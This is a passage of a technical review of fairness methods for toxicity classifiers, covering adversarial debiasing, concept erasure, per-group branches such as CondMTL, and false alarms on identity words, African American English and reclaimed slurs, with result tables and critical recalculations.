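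The totals in the table are the percentage of all test tweets in each dialect that each model wrongly labeled abusive or hateful. They include some toxic tweets that the model put in the wrong toxic category, so not all of these errors are false alarms.

| Training labels | Method | African American English | White-aligned English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | No adversary | 11.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
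| Original mix | Alternating | 11.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Original mix | Gradient reversal | 10.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Same mix | No adversary | 12.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Same mix | Alternating | 13.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Same mix | Gradient reversal | 12.0 | 8.9 | 3.1 |

With the original mix, neither method did much to narrow the gap. With matched labels, both narrowed it considerably, but almost entirely by misclassifying more White-aligned English. Writers of African American English gained nothing from the alternating method and very little from gradient reversal. Overall accuracy was also lower with matched labels, at 77.7 percent without an adversary, 77.0 with the alternating method and 74.9 with gradient reversal, compared with 80 to 81 percent for the models trained on the original mix.

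Matching looks less important on another of their measures. Without an adversary, the models were 19 to 20 points more likely to recognize a normal tweet as normal in one dialect than in the other. Debiasing reduced this gap to 13.5 to 16.2 points with the original mix and 13.5 to 15.0 points with matched labels. Iftimie and Zinn based their conclusion on the error shares and on the sum of three fairness gaps. One of these, the difference in how often the model called tweets abusive, isn't necessarily unfair if abuse is more common in one set of tweets. Matching also made no clear difference when they merged the four labels into toxic and non-toxic.

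Their results for predicting the dialect suggest that gradient reversal had not removed it. A classifier that knows nothing about the dialect has an average recall of 50 percent over the two dialects, even if it always gives the same answer. After gradient reversal on the matched data, the average was 28 percent. Swapping the classifier's two answers would raise this to 72 percent, about the same as without any debiasing, so the dialect was still in the representation but the answers were reversed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had the same problem with one of their losses and dropped it for attributes with only two groups. The alternating method did better here, with an average of 47 percent.

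Iftimie and Zinn did not measure recall on slurs, but they read some of the tweets whose classification changed. Debiasing moved some tweets from "missed" to "correctly flagged", and many of those in African American English contained a form of the N-word that did not seem abusive in context. By the dataset's labels, flagging these tweets improves recall, but Iftimie and Zinn would consider it a false alarm.

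### Hiding which group a comment is about

Group-specific slurs are more at risk when the adversary predicts the group under attack instead of the author's dialect. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) tried to reduce this risk in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* by hiding only some of the information about the target.

They sorted this information into three levels. For "I hate Muslims", the first level records that the comment mentions a group, the second that the group is religious, and the third that it is Muslims. Each level has its own classifier, and a weight on its gradient determines whether the encoder learns that level or hides it. The main model learns whether a comment mentions a group but hides the group's type and which group it is. Another version also keeps the type, because abuse might differ between, say, religious and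 ethnic groups. This would fit Yoder and colleagues' finding that hateful language clusters by demographic category.

The encoder was BERT, trained on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested on about 43,000. To see how the models handled unfamiliar targets, Schäfer and colleagues trained them again without any comments about religion. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Toxicity, all comments | Toxicity, religion (unseen in training) | Toxicity, other comments (trained without religion) | Type of group | Specific group |
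|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64 | 57 | 65 | 25 | 7 |
| Hides that a group is mentioned | 63 | 57 | 58 | – | – |
| Hides the specific group | 63 | 59 | 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Keeps mention and type, hides specific group | 63 | 58 | 62 | 86 | 24 |
| Keeps mention, hides type and specific group | 64 | 58 | 63 | 30 | 8 |
| Masks words linked to groups | 55 | 53 | 57 | 13 | 3 |

Adversarial training hardly affected overall toxicity detection, whereas masking 751 words associated with the groups lowered F1 by 9 points. This suggests that adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on group names with less harm to detection than masking words.

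The models trained to hide the specific group improved by 1 or 2 points on unfamiliar religious targets but lost 1 to 3 points on the other comments. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that their method helps classifiers generalize, but they trained each model only once, so differences this small could come from chance. Hiding whether any group was mentioned did not help with unfamiliar targets and lowered scores on the other comments by 7 points.

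It is also doubtful how well the main model hides the target. Simple classifiers trained alongside the encoder identified the type of group slightly better from its representation than from the ordinary model's, with F1 scores of 30 and 25. Schäfer and colleagues compare it with a model that learns whether a group is mentioned and hides nothing. For that model, the classifiers scored 34 for the type and 10 for the specific group. By that comparison, the adversaries removed a little information about the target. But Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that a new, more flexible classifier might recover more than these simple ones did.

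Results on other datasets were mixed. Averaged over nine of them, F1 was 61 without an adversary and 60 or 61 with one. Adding an adversary lowered F1 from 22 to 17–21 on tweets hostile to Asian people, and from 30 to 21–24 on political tweets. Most versions with an adversary did better than the model without one on a white supremacist forum.

Scores for individual groups varied a lot between similar models. On 280 comments about atheists, the version that kept the type of group scored 10 points higher than the ordinary model, while the main model scored 4 points lower. On 835 comments about Jews, the main model scored 5 points lower than the ordinary model. Schäfer and colleagues note that adversarial training improved results in two thirds of the comparisons for less common groups, though some of these groups had so few comments that classifying a few differently could change the result.

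None of these scores measures the effect on slur detection. About 11 percent of comments in the training collection were toxic. At that rate, the test set would contain roughly 4,900 toxic comments. If 50 of them were recognizable only by a slur against one minority, a model that missed all 50 would lose only about one point of overall recall. HateCheck, one of the nine other datasets, includes separate tests for slurs, so the researchers could have measured this directly. They reported only its overall F1 score, which changed by at most 2 points.

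### Concept erasure in larger models

All these hate speech experiments used encoders from 2019 or earlier. Newer work on hiding social groups mostly uses concept erasure. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the group are independent. It reduces this measure in many small steps designed to preserve the representation's other information. Obliviator brought recovery of the group close to chance on every dataset, which none of the older methods they tested did.

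Akbari and colleagues also compared BERT with larger models on short biographies, hiding gender while predicting the person's profession. Hiding gender reduced accuracy less with Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion) than with BERT. When the method could use the profession labels, DeepSeek's accuracy fell only slightly even with gender almost completely hidden. They argue that smaller models may lose accuracy more because of how they mix up gender and profession than because the two are necessarily connected. If the same is true of dialect and toxicity, the collapse that Xia and colleagues saw after six to eight epochs may be partly due to their small encoder.

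*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) further reduced the accuracy lost to erasure. It trains one network to compress each representation into a version that is independent of the group, and a second network to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the group label. If the second network succeeds, the compressed version must have kept everything except the group. The table gives the approximate accuracy, in percent, of the two methods on the biographies at similar levels of erasure.

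| Language model | Gender recovered | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

For BERT, 56 percent is about what guessing would give. The Llama comparison uses a weaker level of erasure, so Llama's higher profession accuracy doesn't show that it is the easiest model to edit.

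Simai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the group. They acknowledge that when the two are entangled, no method can perfectly erase one and perfectly preserve the other, and that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness. In their simulations, small departures from independence did little harm. A slur used against only one minority is a large departure, since the same word shows both that a post is abusive and whom it attacks. In *MUtE*, which proposes another erasure method, Saillenfest (2026) still describes nonlinear erasure as an open challenge and notes that current methods often reduce accuracy on the main task.

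Neither Akbari and colleagues nor Simai and colleagues tested toxicity detection. The closest experiment classified sentiment in the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used, and both methods hid African American English with less loss of accuracy than earlier methods. Simai and colleagues used toxicity labels, but only to make a language model's output less toxic. Measuring recall on slurs before and after erasure would take little extra work, since HateCheck already has the test sentences.

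## Training a separate branch for each targeted group

Developers can give a classifier the target group's label, or train part of it separately for each group, instead of hiding the group from it. The argument for this comes mostly from research on hiring, lending and college admissions, where the label describes the person being judged. Gupta and colleagues applied this argument to the groups that posts are about.

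### The case for using group labels

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) considers an extreme case in which one feature predicts the label perfectly in two groups but in opposite directions, so a high value means "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. A linear classifier gives the feature the same weight for everyone, so it can't do better than a coin toss in both groups at once, even if it also receives the group label. Two separate linear classifiers would make no mistakes. The paper calls the extra loss from using a single classifier the cost of coupling. It proves that in the worst case this loss is at least 0.25 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, meaning that at least a quarter of all decisions are wrong.

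Slurs seldom create such a conflict. A slur against one minority rarely indicates that a post about another group is harmless, so a single classifier with enough capacity and examples can learn every group's slurs. Separate classifiers should help more when the same words indicate toxicity for one group but not for another, or when a shared classifier misses a small group's patterns because a larger group's dominate the training data.

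Dwork and colleagues' method trains several classifiers for each group, which give different numbers of positive answers. It then picks one classifier per group so that the combination has the lowest joint loss, which can include a penalty for unequal results. If *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> are the two groups' error rates, one possible joint loss is

(1 − λ)(*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub>) + λ|*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>|,

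where λ is the weight on equality. If λ is above 0.5, this loss can reward making a group worse off. For example, with λ = 0.8 and error rates of 10 and 20 percent, the loss is 0.14. Raising the first group's error rate to 20 percent lowers the loss to 0.08, although nobody benefits. At exactly 0.5, only the error rate of the worse-off group counts.

In tests on 47 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature standing in for a sensitive group, decoupling improved results on many datasets and worsened them on far fewer. This result depended on transfer learning, which lets each group's classifier also learn from the other group's data at a reduced weight. Without transfer learning, a single classifier that received the group label did significantly better than separate classifiers on a number of datasets.

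A simpler option is to keep one model and give each group its own threshold. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) compares this with methods that use group labels in training but not in the finished classifier. Adversarial debiasing is one such method, though Lipton and colleagues tested a different one. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair. The method they tested nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. As a result, it rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted several less experienced men because theirs was long.

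Separate thresholds avoid this because they leave the ranking within each group unchanged. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds also lose the least accuracy when a decision-maker wants equal selection rates or equal false-positive rates. On four of five public datasets, separate thresholds made the groups' selection rates nearly equal while matching the accuracy of the group-blind method. The proof assumes that the scores are true probabilities, which may not hold when the dataset is small or unrepresentative. Lipton and colleagues also note that their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity, the measure Gupta and colleagues use.

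Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should affect how people use a prediction, for instance through different thresholds, but not the prediction itself. In their college admissions example, including race made the predictions more useful for both equity and efficiency. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) adds that, at any given level of academic performance in the incoming class, the model that used race allowed a college to admit substantially more Black students. The race-blind model had ranked Black applicants in the wrong order.

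### Objections to using them

Dwork and colleagues point out that some jurisdictions forbid treating groups differently in decisions such as hiring, even if the only difference is in the weights. They add that a badly chosen joint loss could turn decoupling into a tool for discrimination. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that people may regard separate treatment as discrimination in itself, depending on the history of the groups involved.

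These objections apply less directly to target groups. A branch for posts about women gives a post the same score whether a man or a woman wrote it. Commenters could still complain if moderators remove a comment about one group and leave up an equally harsh comment about another.

Developers also need to know which group each post is about. Dwork and colleagues say that treating group membership as a known input is an oversimplification, since the information may be hidden and the groups may be poorly defined. In moderation, a person or a system has to identify the group, and a post may be about several groups or refer to one only in coded language.

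Overlapping groups also leave little data for each branch. Two genders, seven racial groups and five religions make 70 combinations. If Gupta and colleagues' 48,588 training posts were spread evenly over 70 branches, each would have about 700 posts, about 100 of them toxic. Real data is much less even. Dwork and colleagues say it is unclear which combinations to consider or how far to subdivide them.

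### One shared layer and three branches

Gupta and colleagues try to limit the data problem with multi-task learning, in which one network learns several related tasks at once. In their version, Conditional Multi-Task Learning (CondMTL), DistilBERT turns each post into a representation, which goes to a shared layer of 512 units and then to three branches. One branch classifies all posts, one classifies posts about men, and one classifies posts about women. The shared layer can learn insults that can target anyone, while each branch can learn patterns specific to its group.

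Each branch has its own loss. For group *k*, it is

L<sub>*k*</sub> = −(1/*n*<sub>*k*</sub>) Σ [*w*<sub>1</sub> *y* ln *p* + *w*<sub>0</sub> (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where the sum covers only the *n*<sub>*k*</sub> posts in the current batch that are about group *k*. Here *y* is 1 for a toxic post and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the branch's predicted probability that the post is toxic. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub> make up for the rarity of toxic posts. In the full training set, a toxic post counts almost six times as much as a harmless one.

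Training on a post about only men therefore changes the shared layer, the general branch and the men's branch, but not the women's branch. Training on a post about both groups changes all three branches.

### Label contamination

CondMTL differs from Gupta and colleagues' ordinary multi-task baseline only in restricting the sum to relevant posts. The baseline needs a label for every task, so it treats a post about one group as non-toxic for every other group.

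| Post | Ordinary label, men | Ordinary label, women | CondMTL label, men | CondMTL label, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate men" | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic | None |
| "I hate women" | Non-toxic | Toxic | None | Toxic |
| "I love men" | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | None |
| "I hate everybody" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

In the ordinary model, "I hate men" trains the women's branch to treat sentences containing "I hate" as harmless, and "I hate women" does the same to the men's branch. Gupta and colleagues call this label contamination.

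The ordinary labels require each branch to learn both whether a post is toxic and whom it is about. One could defend them, since "I hate men" isn't an attack on women. A network that recognized targets perfectly could learn to treat "hate" as a sign of toxicity in the women's branch only when the post is about women. In this experiment the branches didn't need to learn that distinction, because the researchers already knew each post's target.

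According to the published counts, the training set has 7,099 toxic posts, of which 2,539 are about men only, 3,159 about women only and 1,401 about both. The ordinary scheme therefore trains the women's branch to classify the posts about men only (36 percent of all toxic posts) as harmless, and the men's branch to do the same with the posts about women only (44 percent).

Suppose that 70 percent of posts with a certain phrase are toxic, and that the women's branch can't detect which group a post is about. Only 64 percent of toxic posts keep their toxic label in that branch, so about 45 percent of posts with the phrase would be labeled toxic (0.70 × 0.64). With a threshold of 0.5 and no extra weight on toxic posts, the branch would stop flagging the phrase. In this simple model, contamination lowers scores enough to put moderately suspicious posts below the threshold.

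CondMTL still leaves some doubtful labels. Each comment has one toxicity label and a record of which genders it concerns, but no record of whom the toxicity is aimed at. A comment that praises men and insults women would count as toxic in both branches. A comment that mentions a woman while insulting someone else would count as toxic in the women's branch.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. One branch had to double the numbers 1 to 5, and another had to multiply the numbers 6 to 10 by six. CondMTL learned both rules, while the models whose branches also trained on the other group's numbers got the multiples wrong. This confirms that the loss works as intended, but the two rules conflict far more than abuse of men and abuse of women do.

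### Results for men and women

The main test used 22,586 comments from Civil Comments. Gupta and colleagues compared CondMTL with the ordinary multi-task model, with entirely separate models, and with a cross-stitch network, which has one network per task but shares information between them after every layer. All four used the same frozen encoder and a threshold of 0.5. The table gives results for toxic posts, in percent, including precision (the toxic share of flagged posts).

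| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 23.8 | 23.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Cross-stitch network | 13.3 | 4.6 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary multi-task | 4.2 | 2.8 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
| CondMTL | 28.7 | 31.2 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 86.2 |

All four models are barely more accurate than a model that never flags anything, but their recall differs widely. CondMTL detected seven times as many toxic posts about men as the ordinary multi-task model, and eleven times as many about women. It still missed more than two thirds of the toxic posts about each group.

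The cross-stitch network had low recall but high precision, as expected from a classifier that flags only the most obvious cases. The ordinary multi-task model had low recall and the lowest precision, so flagging only obvious cases can't alone explain its results. This supports the idea that contaminated labels damaged what its branches learned, but the model flagged fewer than 200 posts in each group, so its precision is uncertain.

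Contamination doesn't explain everything. It affected more labels in the men's branch, yet both models with contaminated labels did worse on posts about women. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss this.

CondMTL's advantage over separate models is much smaller and comes with a trade-off. The counts below come from applying the published recall figures to the number of toxic and harmless posts in the test set. The general branch classifies every post, so its counts overlap with those in the other two rows.

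| | Toxic posts caught, separate | Toxic posts caught, CondMTL | False alarms, separate | False alarms, CondMTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's branch | 488 | 645 (+157) | 376 | 635 (+259) |
| Men's branch | 457 | 551 (+94) | 342 | 438 (+96) |
| General branch | 844 | 972 (+127) | 596 | 750 (+154) |

For each extra toxic post it caught, CondMTL raised about one extra false alarm for men and about 1.6 for women. The published figures for women are slightly inconsistent, because the precision in the earlier table implies only about 180 extra false alarms instead of 259. Even 180 is more than the 157 extra toxic posts it caught.

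Whether this is a good trade-off depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a moderator checks each one, reading 416 more posts to find 157 more toxic ones may be worthwhile. If the system deletes flagged posts automatically, it will remove 259 more harmless ones.

### Would a lower threshold do the same?

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, so CondMTL could have higher recall only because it tends to give posts higher scores, not because it better distinguishes toxic posts from harmless ones. One could test this by lowering the separate models' threshold until they produce as many false alarms as CondMTL, then comparing recall. Gupta and colleagues report results only at a threshold of 0.5.

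In the published results for posts about women, the separate model catches 23.6 percent of toxic posts and flags 2.9 percent of harmless ones. If the scores of toxic and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are 1.18 standard deviations apart. As a rough estimate, lowering the threshold until the model flags 4.9 percent of harmless posts, as CondMTL does, would raise its recall to about 31.6 percent, compared with CondMTL's 31.2 percent.

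If CondMTL's actual false-alarm rate for women was the lower rate implied by its precision, the separate model's recall at that rate would be about 29 percent. For men, the separate model's estimated recall is 27.4 percent, compared with CondMTL's 28.7. These estimates suggest that a lower threshold would give the separate models most of CondMTL's advantage, and perhaps all of it for women. The estimates assume that scores follow bell curves, which real scores don't do exactly, so a difference of a point or two either way means little.

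The weights in the loss are another reason to treat 0.5 as an arbitrary threshold for comparing the models. Counting each toxic post almost six times should make a classifier flag many more posts than are really toxic, but CondMTL flagged only about 8 percent of posts about women, when 14 percent were toxic. Gupta and colleagues note that the models leaned towards "non-toxic" despite the weights, but they don't explain why.

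Even if CondMTL is no better at detecting abuse, it is smaller and faster to train than the three separate models, whatever the threshold. It has 615,683 trainable parameters, compared with 1,403,139 for the three models, and it trained in 2,050 seconds instead of 7,200.

### Which group gained

Compared with separate models, CondMTL raised recall by 7.6 points for women and 4.9 for men. The larger group therefore gained more, since the data has 33,283 training posts for women and 26,439 for men. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CondMTL improves recall "for the minority demographic group in particular", although their appendix calls men the minority.

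CondMTL widened the gap in recall between the groups from 0.2 points with the separate models to 2.5. By the equal opportunity standard, the separate models were fairer, though CondMTL protected both groups better. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reduce differences between groups, because it contains no fairness measure. A slightly lower threshold for men would probably remove the gap but cause some more false alarms.

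They repeated the training five times and reported how much accuracy varied between runs, but not how much recall varied. A 2.5-point gap in recall is about 50 toxic posts in either group, so the gap could change from one run to the next.

The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute with adversarial training, because Gupta and colleagues argue against hiding the group but tested no model that hides it. They didn't measure recall on slurs or other terms specific to one group either, so nobody knows whether the extra posts that CondMTL caught contained such terms. Men and women are not an ideal pair for testing separate branches. In Yoder and colleagues' experiments, hateful language clustered by demographic category, which suggests that abuse of men resembles abuse of women more than it resembles antisemitism, for example. Separate branches might help more when the targets differ more.

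The general branch caught 29.0 percent of all toxic posts without using any target label. The two group branches together averaged 30.0 percent, counting posts about both groups twice, so the general branch alone could provide most of CondMTL's recall.

### Finding the target automatically

CondMTL's group branches need a target label for every post they classify. Human annotators supplied these labels in the experiment, but a platform can't have people label every new comment. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024) write in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* that, as far as they know, all earlier models of group-targeted toxicity took the target as given. They trained a model to predict the target instead. It has a frozen encoder, shared layers and one output for each group, so it can assign several targets to a post.

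A detector that is worse at recognizing some groups would pass its errors on to the toxicity classifier. To prevent this, they added a penalty for unequal performance to the ordinary loss:

L = Σ L<sub>*j*</sub> + λ Σ (L<sub>*j*</sub> − L<sub>*k*</sub>)²,

where the first sum covers all groups and the second covers all pairs of groups. The penalty extends a two-group version from Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*. That paper points out that the people who must choose between accuracy and fairness may not know their preferences until they see how a system performs at different settings.

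The detector's main test used 135,556 posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of posts about the group that the model recognizes as such and the percentage of other posts that it correctly rules out.

| Target group | Ordinary loss | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 | 83.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 83.5 |
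| Asian | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| White | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 79.0 |

The penalty helped the two smallest groups most and lowered the largest group's score by three points. The average rose from 77.3 to 82.0 percent. On a second dataset, HateXplain, the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 11.0 to 5.2 points, but the average didn't improve. There, the two groups that the ordinary model recognized best lost 2.5 and 4.3 points, while the others gained between 1.5 and 2.7.

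Even with the penalty, the detector missed an average of 32 percent of the posts about each group in the larger dataset. A group's branch can't catch abuse in posts it never receives, although a general branch would still classify them.

Wrong group labels can also spoil a branch's training data, especially for groups that few posts mention. In an invented example from the same paper, 20 of 200 posts are about group B. If a detector finds 80 percent of them but also assigns 30 percent of the other posts to B, it selects 16 posts about B and 54 that are not. The researchers warn that a model trained on such labels would probably fail to learn the patterns specific to B. They prefer to equalize accuracy across groups, but in their example this still selects 15 posts about B and 41 others, which means 73 percent of the posts in B's branch would not be about B. A low false-alarm rate therefore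 matters more for a rare group than which fairness measure the detector satisfies.

The paper tests only target detection. Nobody appears to have connected such a detector to CondMTL and measured how much recall CondMTL keeps.

### Separate thresholds in practice

Using a separate threshold for each group also requires a target label but no new training. Hardt and colleagues proposed such thresholds to equalize recall. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested them for equalizing overall error rates instead. Surana trained DistilBERT, including its encoder, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. For each identity, Surana searched thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one that brought the error rate closest to that for comments that mention no identity.

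The experiment also included two methods that need group labels only during training. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of identity and toxicity label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) adjusts the weights throughout training so that the groups with the highest loss count for more. The table shows how many percentage points higher each group's error rate was than the rate for comments that mention no identity.

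| Identity mentioned | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, separate thresholds | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.9 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Muslim | 9.3 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Male | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Christian | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Female | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Separate thresholds hardly changed the gaps and made two of them worse. Some of these changes involve very few comments. For example, the increase of 1.9 points for Muslims is about five of the 247 test comments that mention them. Thresholds chosen on a similarly small validation set may also work poorly on new comments.

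Surana blames the failure on harmless comments with extremely high scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. That explanation doesn't fit this model very well, because after ordinary training only 0.5 percent of harmless comments about white people or Muslims scored above 0.9. A more likely reason is that the model ranked comments poorly within some groups, which moving the threshold can't fix. A toxic comment had a 94 percent chance of scoring above a harmless one overall, but only 76 percent among comments that mention white people.

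The result shows that thresholds can't make a classifier as accurate for a group whose comments it ranks badly as it is for other groups. This doesn't contradict Lipton and colleagues, whose proof assumes accurate scores, or Hardt and colleagues, who equalize recall instead of total errors.

Reweighting and group DRO didn't improve the ranking within groups either. Surana found that they mainly shifted the scores of comments about a group relative to other comments. For all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure, this made toxic comments about the group harder to distinguish from harmless comments that mentioned no identity. With ordinary training, a toxic comment about women had a 95 percent chance of scoring above such a harmless comment. Reweighting reduced this to 85 percent and group DRO to 93 percent. For comments about white people, the chance fell from 95 percent to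 83 percent with reweighting and 86 percent with group DRO.

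## False alarms from identity words, dialect and reclaimed slurs

A classifier that learns which words accompany abuse of a group may treat the words themselves as abusive and flag harmless posts about the group or by its members. The words can be neutral names such as "gay", features of a dialect that many members use, or slurs that members have reclaimed. Reclaimed slurs are the hardest to handle because the same word can be an insult from one author and a greeting from another.

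### Neutral names for groups

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments.

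In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58 percent. The same calculation gives 48 percent for "queer" and 6 percent for "heterosexual". These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they explain the high scores. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right more often than not, and it had only about 270 harmless comments with the word to learn from.

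To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words to the training data. This was enough to bring the toxic share of examples containing each word down to the average for comments of similar length. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5 percent. The word "gay" is still part of the classifier's input, but it is no longer strong evidence of toxicity.

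On 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [IDENTITY]", the AUC (the chance that a toxic sentence scores above a harmless one) rose from 0.952 to 0.960. It hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead lowered the AUC on the template sentences to 0.946, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not from having more data.

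A single AUC for all the templates can't show which groups the errors affect, or whether the errors are false alarms or missed abuse. Borkan and colleagues therefore split it into three measures, which differ in where the toxic and harmless comments come from.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | Poor ranking within the group |
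| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | All others | About the group | False alarms for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | All others | Missed abuse of the group |

None of the three measures depends on a threshold or on how common toxic comments are in each group. Borkan and colleagues applied them to two versions of Google's Perspective, using the same kind of template sentences. The developers had added harmless examples to the later version.

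| Word in the sentence | Subgroup AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about someone else 57 percent of the time. The first version ranked the sentences containing "homosexual" almost perfectly against each other but scored all of them too high. A separate threshold for the group could fix that kind of error, but not the poor ranking within groups that Surana found.

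The results on real comments were less encouraging. The later version did better on short comments, where the developers had added most of the examples, but its performance changed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom the developers had added no examples.

Dixon and colleagues point out that automatic deletion based on such scores would make it harder to discuss topics related to gay people. But if moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, they would publish harmless comments containing "gay" sooner than other harmless comments.

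### Dialect and the labels

A classifier can also be biased against a group whose name never appears in the text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined the two Twitter collections that Xia and colleagues later used for adversarial training. They used software to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the 2018 collection.

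Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. For each category, the table shows the percentage of tweets with other labels that the classifier wrongly put in that category.

| Collection | Wrong category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| 2017 | Neither hateful nor offensive | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| 2018 | Abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |
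| 2018 | Not hateful, abusive or spam | 4.2 | 30.5 |

The classifiers raised far more false alarms for African American English and missed more objectionable tweets in White-aligned English. To check that this wasn't an artefact of the dialect software, Sap and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. This difference suggests bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues assumed.

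The labels could have been correct if the tweets in African American English in these collections were more offensive. Sap and colleagues tested this by having new annotators rate 1,351 tweets. Some annotators saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and others were prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

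| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Annotators were almost a third less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone when they had the author's likely race in mind. Many of the labels therefore depend on what annotators know about the author. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

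Adversarial training leaves such labels in place, so a harmless tweet with a toxic label still counts as toxic in both training and testing.

### Why reclaimed slurs are harder

With a word like "gay", more harmless examples can teach a classifier to look at the rest of the sentence. A reclaimed slur may leave it nothing to look at. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts with such a slur, with these invented counts:

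| Author | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 570 | 30 |
| Members of the group | 20 | 380 |

If the posts are otherwise alike, a classifier that takes only the text as input has to treat them all the same way. Flagging everything is the more accurate choice, since 59 percent are toxic, but it produces 410 false alarms, 380 of them on posts by members of the group the slur insults. Leaving everything up misses 590 toxic posts. A classifier that was also given the author's group could flag the outsiders' posts and leave the members' posts up, with only 50 errors. A larger encoder can't eliminate the extra errors by itself, because the author's group isn't in the text.

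Some posts contain clues that a slur is being reclaimed. "Wussup" followed by a reclaimed form of the N-word reads as a greeting, though in an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 90 percent, compared with 7 percent for "What's up, bro!" Dialect is another clue, since it makes it more likely that the author belongs to the group. Training a classifier to ignore dialect could therefore reduce false alarms on ordinary tweets in African American English but make reclaimed slurs harder to recognize. Dialect is an uncertain clue, though. As Sap and colleagues note, many African Americans don't use African American English in every context, or at all, and other people use it too.

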